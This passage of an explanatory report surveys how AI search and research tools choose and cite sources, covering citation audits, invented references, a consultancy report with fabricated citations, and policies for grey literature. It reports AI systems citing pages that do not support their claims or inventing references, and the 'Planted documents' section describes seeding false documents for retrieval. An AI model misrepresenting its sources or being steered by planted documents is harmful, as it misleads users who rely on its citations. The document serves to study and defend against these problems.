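Researchers could use the same measure for grey literature. They could attribute one evaluation to a company, a city government, a university or an unknown author, then write a second version of each without a comparison group. If changing the publisher's name moved the model's estimate more than removing the comparison group did, the estimate would depend mainly on who published the report.

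## What kinds of sources do AI search and research tools cite?

Researchers chose the documents that the model read in the experiments above, but in ordinary use a search tool finds the documents and the model decides which to cite. Three large audits from 2026 examined these choices, and in the largest, half of the citations went to blogs, social media and companies. None counted grey literature separately, but their categories give some idea of where it appears.

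### Where ten models got their evidence

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put each of 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took the questions from 28 forums, on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, which they chose because good answers need expertise and companies have a reason to influence them. They ran the questions over 15 days in March and April 2026, using a prompt that expressed no preference about sources. They then tried to download every cited page, which left 761,495 citations they could check. They call the dataset CiteTrace.

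| Type of source | Share of citations | Grey literature it would include |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs and social media | 29.2% | Practitioner blogs |
| Companies | 21.1% | White papers, system cards |
| Official institutions | 17.5% | Reports from governments, non-profits and universities |
| Wikis and forums | 13.5% | Little |
| News | 9.9% | None |
| Research | 8.8% | None |

The last column is a rough reading of the paper's definitions. "Research" covers only peer-reviewed papers, so theses, preprints and working papers must be counted elsewhere in the table. The company figure includes product pages and technical documentation, so we can't add up the rows to get a share for grey literature.

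The distinction between blogs and companies is also unclear. Two pages that the paper presents as blogs belong to a probiotics business and a fitness app, although its definitions put corporate blogs under companies. A single small model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the pages. On a test sample of 200, its labels for source type matched the human consensus 83% of the time.

Missing pages are a bigger problem. Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58% of the web addresses. Forums and social media often blocked their crawler, so the true share of these sources is probably higher than the audit found. The crawler also couldn't read PDFs and office documents, which received about 9% of all citations. Many official reports exist only as PDFs, so the audit probably undercounts them too. Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful for source suitability, because many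 of the missing PDFs would have counted as suitable.

### A source that suits one subject and not another

Seo and colleagues scored the suitability of each source type for each subject from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means the source is unsuitable. Six of the ten subjects in the full matrix are below.

| Subject | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
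| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the matrix, a blog scores 4 for cooking, which is classed as everyday life, and 1 for medicine. Forums get the top score for programming because developers use sites such as Stack Overflow to test each other's solutions. Ten specialists or researchers in each subject independently rated the combinations of source type and subject, and their average always differed from the matrix score by less than two points.

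By this standard, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources. The share was higher in medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than in other subjects (21.1%), partly because the matrix is stricter about those three. For example, a company's page fails in medicine but passes in most other subjects.

The matrix is a reliability prior that varies by subject, which is better than giving every blog the same score, but it doesn't account for how a document reached its conclusion. If the judge classed both as technical, Corvane's white paper would score 3 and pass, while the security engineer's blog post about a fair test would score 2 and fail. The judge also classifies the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. It could therefore class a lifestyle page with some medical advice as everyday life and pass it, even when a model cites the page to answer a medical question.

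A second matrix compares what the user wants with the purpose of the page. A promotional page gets a score of 1 when the user wants a fact or an explanation. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test, partly because the judge classed 2.5% of cited pages as promotional. Companies published 21.1% of the cited pages. A white paper that looks like research would probably count as informative.

### Suitable sources or faithful use of them

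Seo and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare each cited passage with the page behind it. It rated 61.2% of the passages as fully supported. In another 24.5%, it could not find the main claim on the page, and in 6.1%, it judged that the claim came from a loosely related part of the page or a different context. These last two groups make up the paper's fidelity failure rate of 30.6%. The rate excludes claims that the page contradicted, which were only 1.1% of the total.

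The models that chose the most suitable sources tended to do worst on fidelity. The table shows one model from each provider.

| Model | Citations to official sources | Citations to blogs | Unsuitable source | Fidelity failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 19.3% | 26.0% | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 33.3% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
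| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 13.3% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 31.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku differ the most. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited the fitness app's blog and matched its wording almost exactly. When asked about a claim that 99% of people infected with COVID-19 have no significant illness, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and wrote that about 99.4% did not die. The judge called this fabricated because the number is not on the page, but GPT-5 had calculated it correctly from the page's estimates of 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections. GPT-5 should have said that the figure was its own calculation.

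That example suggests why the trade-off exists. A blog often answers the user's exact question, so a model can repeat the answer. An official report may contain only the underlying numbers, so the model has to work out the answer itself, and a strict judge will mark that answer as unsupported.

Seo and colleagues' method of extracting citations could also have exaggerated the gap. For OpenAI's models, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which might include a claim from elsewhere. For Claude, they used a field called "cited_text" in Anthropic's records. Sharma and Suchdev (2026) note in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* that Anthropic's citation records include excerpts from the cited sources. If the field held such excerpts, the judge was partly comparing pages with themselves, and Claude's low failure rate is weak evidence about its answers. The extraction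 method can't explain the whole gap, because Perplexity's reasoning model did much better than GPT-5 under the same two-sentence method.

The trade-off doesn't always hold either. Claude Haiku did better than Gemini 3 Flash on both measures, and with only five providers, the overall pattern could be a coincidence.

### How much depends on the provider

Models from the same provider had similar results. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variance between models in suitability and 88% in fidelity. But differences between models accounted for only about 4% of the variance between individual citations in suitability and about 9% in fidelity, so most of the variation was between citations from the same model.

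Seo and colleagues think that the provider's search system largely determines which sources a model cites. The results for Perplexity's two models support this, since the reasoning model had about half the fidelity failures of the standard one (18.0% against 34.1%) but cited unsuitable sources about as often. OpenAI's results support it less, because 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5 mini, even though both models used the same search tool. The experiment can't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model, and any effect of extracting citations differently for each provider would also appear as a difference between providers.

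An answer with several citations is quite likely to contain a bad one. The share of answers with at least one failure of any kind ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, up to 96% of users encounter such a citation, but the figure in its introduction is up to 90%. The detailed results support 96%, but as a share of the worst model's answers, since the study did not count users.

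### Scoring the quality of the page

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, used a broader idea of quality. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other subjects. The systems were eight language models, three AI search tools and ordinary Google Search, represented by its top five results. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria:

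- relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality, which concern the content;
- freshness, the accountability of the author, the accountability of the owner, the authority of the website and a clear layout, which concern the page.

The overall score gives each content criterion 1.5 times the weight of the others. If $c_i$ are the three content scores and $m_j$ the other five, it is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{1.5\sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{5} m_j}{47.5}$$

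GPT-5 came first with 89.1 and led on six of the eight criteria. The other 11 systems all scored between 78.3 and 83.4, so their order could easily change with different questions. Google Search came seventh. One author is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

Jin and colleagues tuned the scoring model on 45 pages graded by two graduate students and seem to have measured its accuracy on the same pages. Its average error was 0.91 points for freshness and between 0.37 and 0.56 for the other criteria. Most of the systems' averages differ by less than this error on any one criterion, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference.

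None of the criteria covers whether a study had a comparison group. Corvane's white paper has a named author, an identifiable owner, a date and presumably a clear layout. Suppose it scores 5 on each of these and on relevance, 4 on the website's authority, and 3 on both accuracy and neutrality. Its overall score would then be 85, higher than the average score for sources from any system except GPT-5.

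### Google's AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending US searches, about half of them on sport. Summaries appeared for 7,583 of the searches and cited a median of eight sources.

They rated each website's credibility from 0 to 1, using scores that earlier researchers had built from expert and public ratings of news sites. The cited sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the first page of results. Social media and similar platforms made up 14.2% of the citations but 49.9% of the first-page links. Of the cited websites, 29.8% were not on the first page, although Google says the summaries are "backed up by top web results". These websites had slightly higher credibility scores than the cited websites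 that were on the first page.

Whether the summary's sources score higher than ordinary search results depends on how far down the page a user looks. In searches where both had scores, the top result averaged 0.777 and the summary's sources averaged 0.740. The top five results averaged 0.740, almost the same as the summary's sources at 0.734. The summary's sources scored clearly higher only when the comparison included lower-ranked results, many of them from social media.

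The scores also covered only 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links. Most of the unrated websites were social platforms or brand sites, such as the National Football League's. A rating system built for news is therefore of little use for judging company reports.

### How the three audits fit together

The audits used different standards, so their results don't contradict each other.

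| Audit | Questions | Standard for a good source | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Expert forums | Right type for its subject | A fixed pass mark |
| Jin and colleagues | Shopping, facts, debates | Eight features of the page | Other systems |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Reputation of the website | Google's results page |

A summary can cite better sources than a results page full of social media and still cite many that are unsuitable for medicine. The studies agree where they make similar comparisons. Jin and colleagues scored three Gemini models slightly below Google's top five results (78.3 to 79.4, against 79.9), and Xu and colleagues also found the AI Overviews slightly below the top five. GPT-5 had the best sources in both audits that included it.

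The estimates of fidelity are harder to compare because the studies used different tests. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found no proper support for 11.0%, accepting a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it. In CiteTrace, Google's models had a failure rate of 31.9%, but Seo and colleagues checked each passage only against the page attached to it, so a correct claim with the wrong link counted as a failure. Even the 11.0% may be too high, since Xu and colleagues did not read the cited social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

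The stricter test is more useful for someone who wants to check a figure from a government report, because a link to the wrong page is little help even if the right page is elsewhere in the list.

### What research tools leave out

Tools made for researchers often search an index of academic papers instead of the whole web. This keeps out most blogs and sales pages, but it can also exclude grey literature before the tool ranks any results. In a keynote on AI search tools for evidence synthesis, Featherstone (2026) therefore advised reviewers to always check where a tool's data come from and what gaps the data have.

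OpenScholar answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers, according to *Eliot* (2026), which describes a tool for following research trends. A collection like this would not include the city's school meals report unless somebody had also deposited it as a paper. *Eliot* also describes Consensus, which searches a large literature database and shows how far studies agree. If the database contains few unpublished studies, publication bias could make Consensus show more agreement than the full evidence supports.

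According to its help page, Elicit, an assistant for literature reviews, covers journal articles, conference proceedings, preprints and working papers, but not books, dissertations or non-academic publications. It searches OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. Elicit warns that automated searches may be worse at finding grey literature and some clinical trial reports. A guide from Oregon State University Libraries says Elicit also searches trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, one of the grey sources that Cochrane considers most important.

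Leaving out dissertations could matter a good deal in some fields. For example, an assistant without them would tend to overstate how well psychotherapy works for children and adolescents, because dissertations on it reported much smaller effects than published studies. The same rule excludes most system cards and agency reports, although a preprint with no outside checks can be included.

An index can exclude grey literature even when the tool searches the web. *Distribird* (2026) describes a system that finds published estimates for use in scientific models. The system has an optional web search, but it checks the results against Semantic Scholar before including them, to guard against invented references. A genuine agency report that Semantic Scholar doesn't list would presumably fail this check too.

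These descriptions cover what the indexes are meant to contain, not how much grey literature a search finds. Researchers could measure how much each tool finds by giving it the questions from completed systematic reviews and counting how many of the unpublished studies in those reviews it retrieves.

"Deep research" products, which search the open web for several minutes and write a long report, have fewer restrictions. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) tested OpenAI's and Google's versions by asking them to survey language technology research for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both cited social media such as Facebook and Reddit and relied mostly on existing surveys instead of the original work. The researchers looked at only a few reports and rated them themselves, so this is weak evidence about the products in general. The products have also changed since.

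Sharma and Suchdev gave two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, web search and asked each 18 times to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The GPT-5.6 Terra agent gave 94% of its citations to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. It opened the documents and searched them for particular figures. Company filings are grey literature from interested parties, but they are safer sources than a typical white paper because companies face legal penalties for false statements in them.

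The Anthropic agent cited an average of 35 sources per report, compared with seven for the OpenAI agent. It wrote from the search results without opening any pages. On average, two of its reports had 5% of their sources in common, compared with 44% for the OpenAI agent. When an agent's sources vary this much, a single report doesn't reliably show which grey literature the agent can find.

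## How do invented references and false documents get into the evidence?

The pages in those audits existed, even when they were poor sources. A research assistant can also cite a page that has never existed, or a real document whose contents somebody made up. The model may invent a reference itself or retrieve a report containing material that another model invented. A company or campaign can also plant a false document for assistants to find. These problems need different checks. A link checker would catch an invented web address but pass a planted page, because its address works.

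### Links to pages that never existed

Models invent many references when they write from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites *GhostCite* (2026), in which 13 models had hallucination rates between 14% and 95%. Rao and colleagues add that nearly all such research has tested models without web search.

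The researchers tested ten models and agents that could search. If a link led to an error or failed to connect, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and gone offline. If there was no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated. The table shows half of the systems.

| System | Dead links | Dead links with no archived copy |
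|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from the Gemini agent, which did by far the worst. It averaged 113 links per question, so a typical report had about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight ordinary search models. Newer models have since replaced all ten systems.

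Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, but their method may exaggerate how often models invent grey literature. The archive doesn't have every page, and a real page that disappears before anyone archives it counts as hallucinated. This is more likely to happen to a council's PDF than to a newspaper article.

They then gave three models a short program that checks links, and let the models replace any that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final figures are probably too low. Between 10% and 20% of links gave an unclear result, often because a site blocked the program. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final figures. The method also needs a capable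 model. GPT-5 nano used the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

A stricter remedy, which Rao and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to let an agent cite only pages it has visited. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that tools searching a fixed collection of papers can apply a similar rule more easily. However, those collections leave out most agency reports.

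### Working links that don't support the claim

A citation's link can work even when the page it leads to doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

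They then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, although more than 92% of links worked at every depth. Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information. That is plausible, but the scoring may also penalize long reports more, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge unsure, so the 16.7% doesn't mean the other claims were false. Some may have combined figures from several pages, a problem that also affected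 the fidelity failures in CiteTrace.

Long grey reports could do especially badly on such tests. The judge received only 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page for the question about topic. If it received the same extract when checking facts, it would mark a correct figure from page 57 of the school meals report as unsupported.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where these errors begin in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were inventions, and the rest were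 citation problems.

The researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%, with no loss of quality. The extracts could also matter for grey literature, because a description such as "the company's survey of its own customers" can easily disappear when one model summarises another's notes.

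### Reports that contain a model's inventions

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a welfare compliance scheme, at a cost of A$440,000. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that it cited academic work that doesn't exist and attributed words to a Federal Court judgment that were not in it. The report was dated 4 July, and a new version that appeared on the department's website in October removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee.

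Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Correspondence from DEWR includes a media enquiry passing on a welfare academic's concerns about the references, so an outside reader seems to have noticed problems that Deloitte and the department had missed.

Until it was corrected, this report would have scored well under most methods of rating sources. It came from a well-known firm, appeared on a government website and had the kind of reference list that earns a good rating on the AACODS checklist. An assistant could also have quoted the report exactly and still passed on the invented judgment.

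Entire papers can be fabricated too. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* describes a search of Google Scholar for two phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as of my last knowledge update". The researchers found 227 papers and judged that 139 involved undisclosed use of ChatGPT. This method catches only authors who didn't read their own text closely, so it gives little indication of the total. Many of the papers appeared in several places. The 20 on health, for example, were at 46 web addresses. A system that counts agreement between websites could mistake the copies for separate studies.

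### How far invented references spread

Estimates of how many papers contain invented references vary widely. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with a company that screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the publications screened, and probably an underestimate, since the reporters didn't check the rest. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes another analysis, which found a rate of one in 458 (0.2%) among biomedical papers from 2025, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose to one in 277 in early 2026. The two analyses covered different subjects and used different tests, which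 may explain the gap.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, about half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that the number of invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

Invented references also turn up again in other papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many references in four large collections match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four. This shows that such references are becoming more common, but not how often a typical one is cited. Authors and editors evidently overlooked invented references even without AI. Before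 language models, Elsevier made up an article on academic writing to illustrate how to format references. It had almost 400 citations by the time of Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), and more than 500 two years later, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019).

A more recent example is a nonexistent article attributed to the education researcher Ben Williamson. Tay mentions that it had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and Williamson (2026) followed them through the literature in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*. The researchers who cited it did not necessarily copy it from each other. A study summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways, so several people could have independently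 received the same invented reference. Either way, an assistant that accepts a reference because other papers cite it would accept this one.

### Planted documents

The Google Scholar study warns of "evidence hacking", coordinated attempts to manipulate the evidence a society relies on. Google Scholar lets any author upload papers, and 57% of the fabricated papers were on policy-relevant subjects. The study doesn't show that anyone wrote them to mislead assistants, so they are stronger evidence that such manipulation is possible than that it has happened.

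Planting a document for retrieval probably takes much less text than changing what a model learns in training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to train each false claim into a model, though they didn't try to find the minimum. For retrieval, one document that closely matches the question may be enough. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test, false documents made up 8% of the collection but 32% of the results before reranking, partly because they closely matched the queries.

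A medical model trained on a small specialised collection could be more exposed to false documents than a general model. If somebody planted 1,000 false articles of 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.00001% of a general training run of 10 trillion tokens, but 0.1% of a medical collection of one billion tokens. The effect on the model's answers would depend on how often the same claims appeared in its other training data, and on whether filters removed the articles.

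Promotional documents are harder to define. Corvane could open a web page with a buyer's exact question, a tactic that worked in Wan and colleagues' experiment, and then accurately report the 40% from its survey. The page would contain nothing false, and Corvane could reasonably call it marketing.

### Is grey literature the weaker point?

The best comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match, so they treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the increase since then. If $u_t$ is the share of unmatched references in month $t$ and $u_0$ is the earlier share, the estimate is roughly

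$$h_t = u_t - u_0$$

| Collection | Contents | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles, mainly biomedical | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% |

SSRN's rate of invented references is seven times that of PubMed Central, but part of the difference probably comes from the subject, since social scientists seem to use AI tools more in their writing than biologists do. bioRxiv and PubMed Central are the closest match in subject, and the bioRxiv preprints had a slightly lower rate. Peer review removed few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

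These figures don't cover government reports or white papers. Zhao and colleagues expect more errors in such documents, because they are harder to check, but did not measure them. Their method removes references that don't look academic before counting, so an invented ministry report would not count towards the rates in the table. The method would also miss a nonexistent article that several papers already cite, because it accepts repeated citation in Google Scholar as evidence that a work is real.

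Fabricated papers appear in journals too. Of the 139 in the Google Scholar study, 108 were in journals and 31 were student or working papers. Of the journal papers, 89 were in journals missing from the main citation databases, so a tool restricted to indexed journals would have excluded them but not the other 19. We can't calculate how common fabrication is in each kind of document, because the study doesn't report how many of each Google Scholar contains.

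Journals also attract paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, many of which are fabricated. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigations of the publisher Hindawi, which Wiley owns, led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. Mills have less reason to produce grey reports, because their customers usually need journal articles for their careers. A company with a product to sell has more reason to produce them, because it can post a white paper without persuading an editor.

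Retraction counts can make journals look worse than they are, because grey publishers rarely have a formal way to retract anything. A department can replace or delete a faulty PDF without any database recording the change. On this evidence, peer review is a weak defence against invented references, and a large part of the problem lies outside grey literature. No one has measured whether agency reports and white papers are worse than journals.

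### What each check can catch

An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's findings are wrong. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental journal article that cited a distorted version of a real preprint. The journal corrected the reference, and one of the article's authors said the error did not affect the conclusions. A check should therefore identify which claim depends on the missing source.

The table applies the main checks to each problem. The entries are judgements based on how the checks work, because no experiment has compared them all.

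| Check | Model invents a reference | Report contains invented references | Somebody plants a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link or identifier | Catches most | Works only on the report's own reference list | Passes it |
| Compare title and authors with the official record | Catches some that have a real identifier | Works only on the report's own reference list | Passes it |
| Match the claim to a passage | Catches unsupported claims | Passes anything the report states | Passes it |
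| Trace a figure or quotation to its first publication | Catches it | Catches it if the original doesn't exist | Can show that the only source is an interested party |
| Look for retractions and corrections | Little use | Helps once somebody has noticed | Helps once somebody has noticed |

An invented reference can include a real identifier, so checking that the identifier opens isn't enough. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 invented references among the 9,012 he could check (0.14%). Nine of the 13 mixed real and false details. Two of those nine gave the correct arXiv number for a real paper but altered its title and invented or added authors, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to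 find the rest.

Checkers can also reject genuine work. İlter's first version, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the references could not be found. Most of these were errors in reading PDFs, such as identifiers with extra text attached, and none of the references he could trace back from that list was fabricated. Even the better method sent 326 references for manual review. The 79 grey documents among them, including technical reports, theses and model cards, outnumbered the invented references six to one. A research assistant that deleted every reference it couldn't find in an academic database would lose many real grey documents for each fake it removed. It would be safer to look for the missing references on the issuing body's website first, and mark any it still can't find as unverified.

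Matching claims to passages, the natural next step, tests only whether the assistant represented its source fairly. If the Deloitte report says that a judge wrote a certain sentence, the assistant's claim will match the report even if the judge never wrote it. To find the error, the assistant has to open the judgment and look for the words. Savić recommends SIFT, a routine developed by the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield. Its last step is to trace claims, quotations and images to their original context. Tracing would also show which vendors merely repeat Corvane's figure, but it would not reveal the flaws in Corvane's survey.

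Tracing every sentence this way would be slow. Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents record the evidence for and against each claim as they write, and would judge a system partly by how much effort a reader needs to check its claims. An assistant could also save work by tracing only the figures and quotations its answer depends on.

Retraction checks take little effort where a record exists, and INSPECT-SR puts them first for clinical trials, but they are still easy to neglect. Science-Based Medicine's *Zombie Science* mentions a 2005 paper that was retracted in 2010, and about half of its 667 citations came after the retraction. For grey literature, the nearest equivalent is to fetch the current copy from the publisher's website and compare it with the one in the index. An assistant that did this in October 2025 would have found the corrected Deloitte report, but if it had relied on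 a stored copy, it could have kept citing the invented judgment.

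## Should a research assistant exclude, down-weight or label grey literature?

A grey report with genuine references can still be wrong, so an assistant needs a policy for ordinary grey documents as well as checks for fabrication. It can exclude them all, down-weight them by source type, appraise each one, or include them all with a visible label. The best choice depends mainly on how well the system can tell sound documents from unsound ones, and on how much harm an unsound document does compared with the benefit of a sound one.

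### Who uses each policy

Exclusion is easiest to defend when a wrong answer could injure somebody and nobody has time to check the sources. A doctor choosing a dose can't stop to appraise a company's white paper. Language models often repeat claims from a lone bad source even after an instruction to discard it, so it is safer to keep the source from reaching the model at all. OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, advertises support for "high-stakes clinical decisions" with answers grounded in peer-reviewed literature. Consensus offers a similar restriction as an option called Medical Mode, which searches 1,000 top medical journals, according to the TMC Library Newsletter.

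But OpenEvidence also draws on the FDA and the CDC, whose reports are grey literature. Its rule is in effect a list of trusted publishers, which is probably safer than a strict ban, since FDA files have corrected the published record on some drugs. It is hard to say how much the restriction improves the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, calls the evidence on the tool heterogeneous. Researchers would have to test the same tool with and without other grey sources to isolate the effect.

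Down-weighting keeps a weak source available for questions that nothing better answers. It treats all documents of one type alike and requires almost no extra resources, as in the scheme of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon. Canada's Drug Agency has built a search tool that partly works this way. For one type of report, its staff check as many as 79 websites by hand, which takes about 12.5 hours. Featherstone describes the new tool as searching Google and a list of websites the agency already uses. A language model can then score each result from 0 to 10 for relevance, following instructions that include a hierarchy of sources. In April 2026, the agency was starting to compare the tool with its usual searches.

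Appraising each source is the fairest way to treat sound reports from unlikely places, such as the security engineer's blog post. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, requires each chapter team to appraise the quality and validity of every source (IPCC, 2018). In the same rules, the panel acknowledges that reports from governments, industry and research institutions can be crucial. But it gives priority to peer-reviewed work and bars blogs and social media completely, so an IPCC author couldn't use a fair test that appeared only on a blog. The panel had tightened its rules in 2011. When a *New Scientist* article criticised its decisions the next year, its secretariat defended the "appropriate use" of unreviewed sources, according to the environmental policy institute IISD (2012).

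Labels leave the decision to readers, who may have information the system lacks, such as whether a rough estimate is good enough. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) says PubMed has been piloting the inclusion of preprints under their own publication type. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and grey literature, uses more detailed labels, scoring grey sources on a 15-item checklist and sorting them into credibility bands. Sources with at least 9 but fewer than 12 points may support a theme "with caution", alongside peer-reviewed work where possible. Corvane's white paper scored 10.5 on a similar form, so it would carry that warning instead of simply passing.

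Other reviewers also keep weak sources but limit their influence. *The growing burden of mental health and the role of digital technologies*, a review of 140 grey sources, kept the low-scoring ones and flagged them to test whether the conclusions change without them. *Who leads exercise for older adults?* used appraisal to decide how much weight to give each source and excluded none automatically.

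Labels help only readers who can judge them. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), people without expertise marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy. The researchers considered this too generous and attributed it to the outlets' popularity. A well-known company's name on a white paper could also lead readers to trust it too readily.

### An example with 40 documents

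Suppose a search finds 40 grey documents, of which 30 are sound and 10 are unsound, and appraisal classifies 80% of each kind correctly. Inclusion keeps 30 sound and 10 unsound documents, appraisal keeps 24 and 2, and exclusion keeps none. If each sound document does one unit of good and each unsound one does $h$ units of harm, the policies are worth

$$V_{\text{include}} = 30 - 10h, \qquad V_{\text{appraise}} = 24 - 2h, \qquad V_{\text{exclude}} = 0$$

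If we ignore the effort of appraisal, inclusion is best when $h$ is below 0.75, appraisal is best when $h$ is between 0.75 and 12, and exclusion is best when $h$ is above 12. Somebody collecting ideas for a project may lose only a few minutes to a bad source, so $h$ might be 0.2. For a question about a drug dose, $h$ might be 20, and appraisal would do 16 units more harm than good.

These thresholds depend on the error rates. If appraisal keeps a share $a$ of the sound documents and rejects a share $b$ of the unsound ones, it is the best policy when

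$$\frac{3(1-a)}{b} < h < \frac{3a}{1-b}$$

The 3 is the ratio of sound to unsound documents.

| Sound documents kept | Unsound documents rejected | Inclusion is best if $h$ is below | Exclusion is best if $h$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 27 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.75 | 12 |
| 60% | 60% | 2 | 4.5 |
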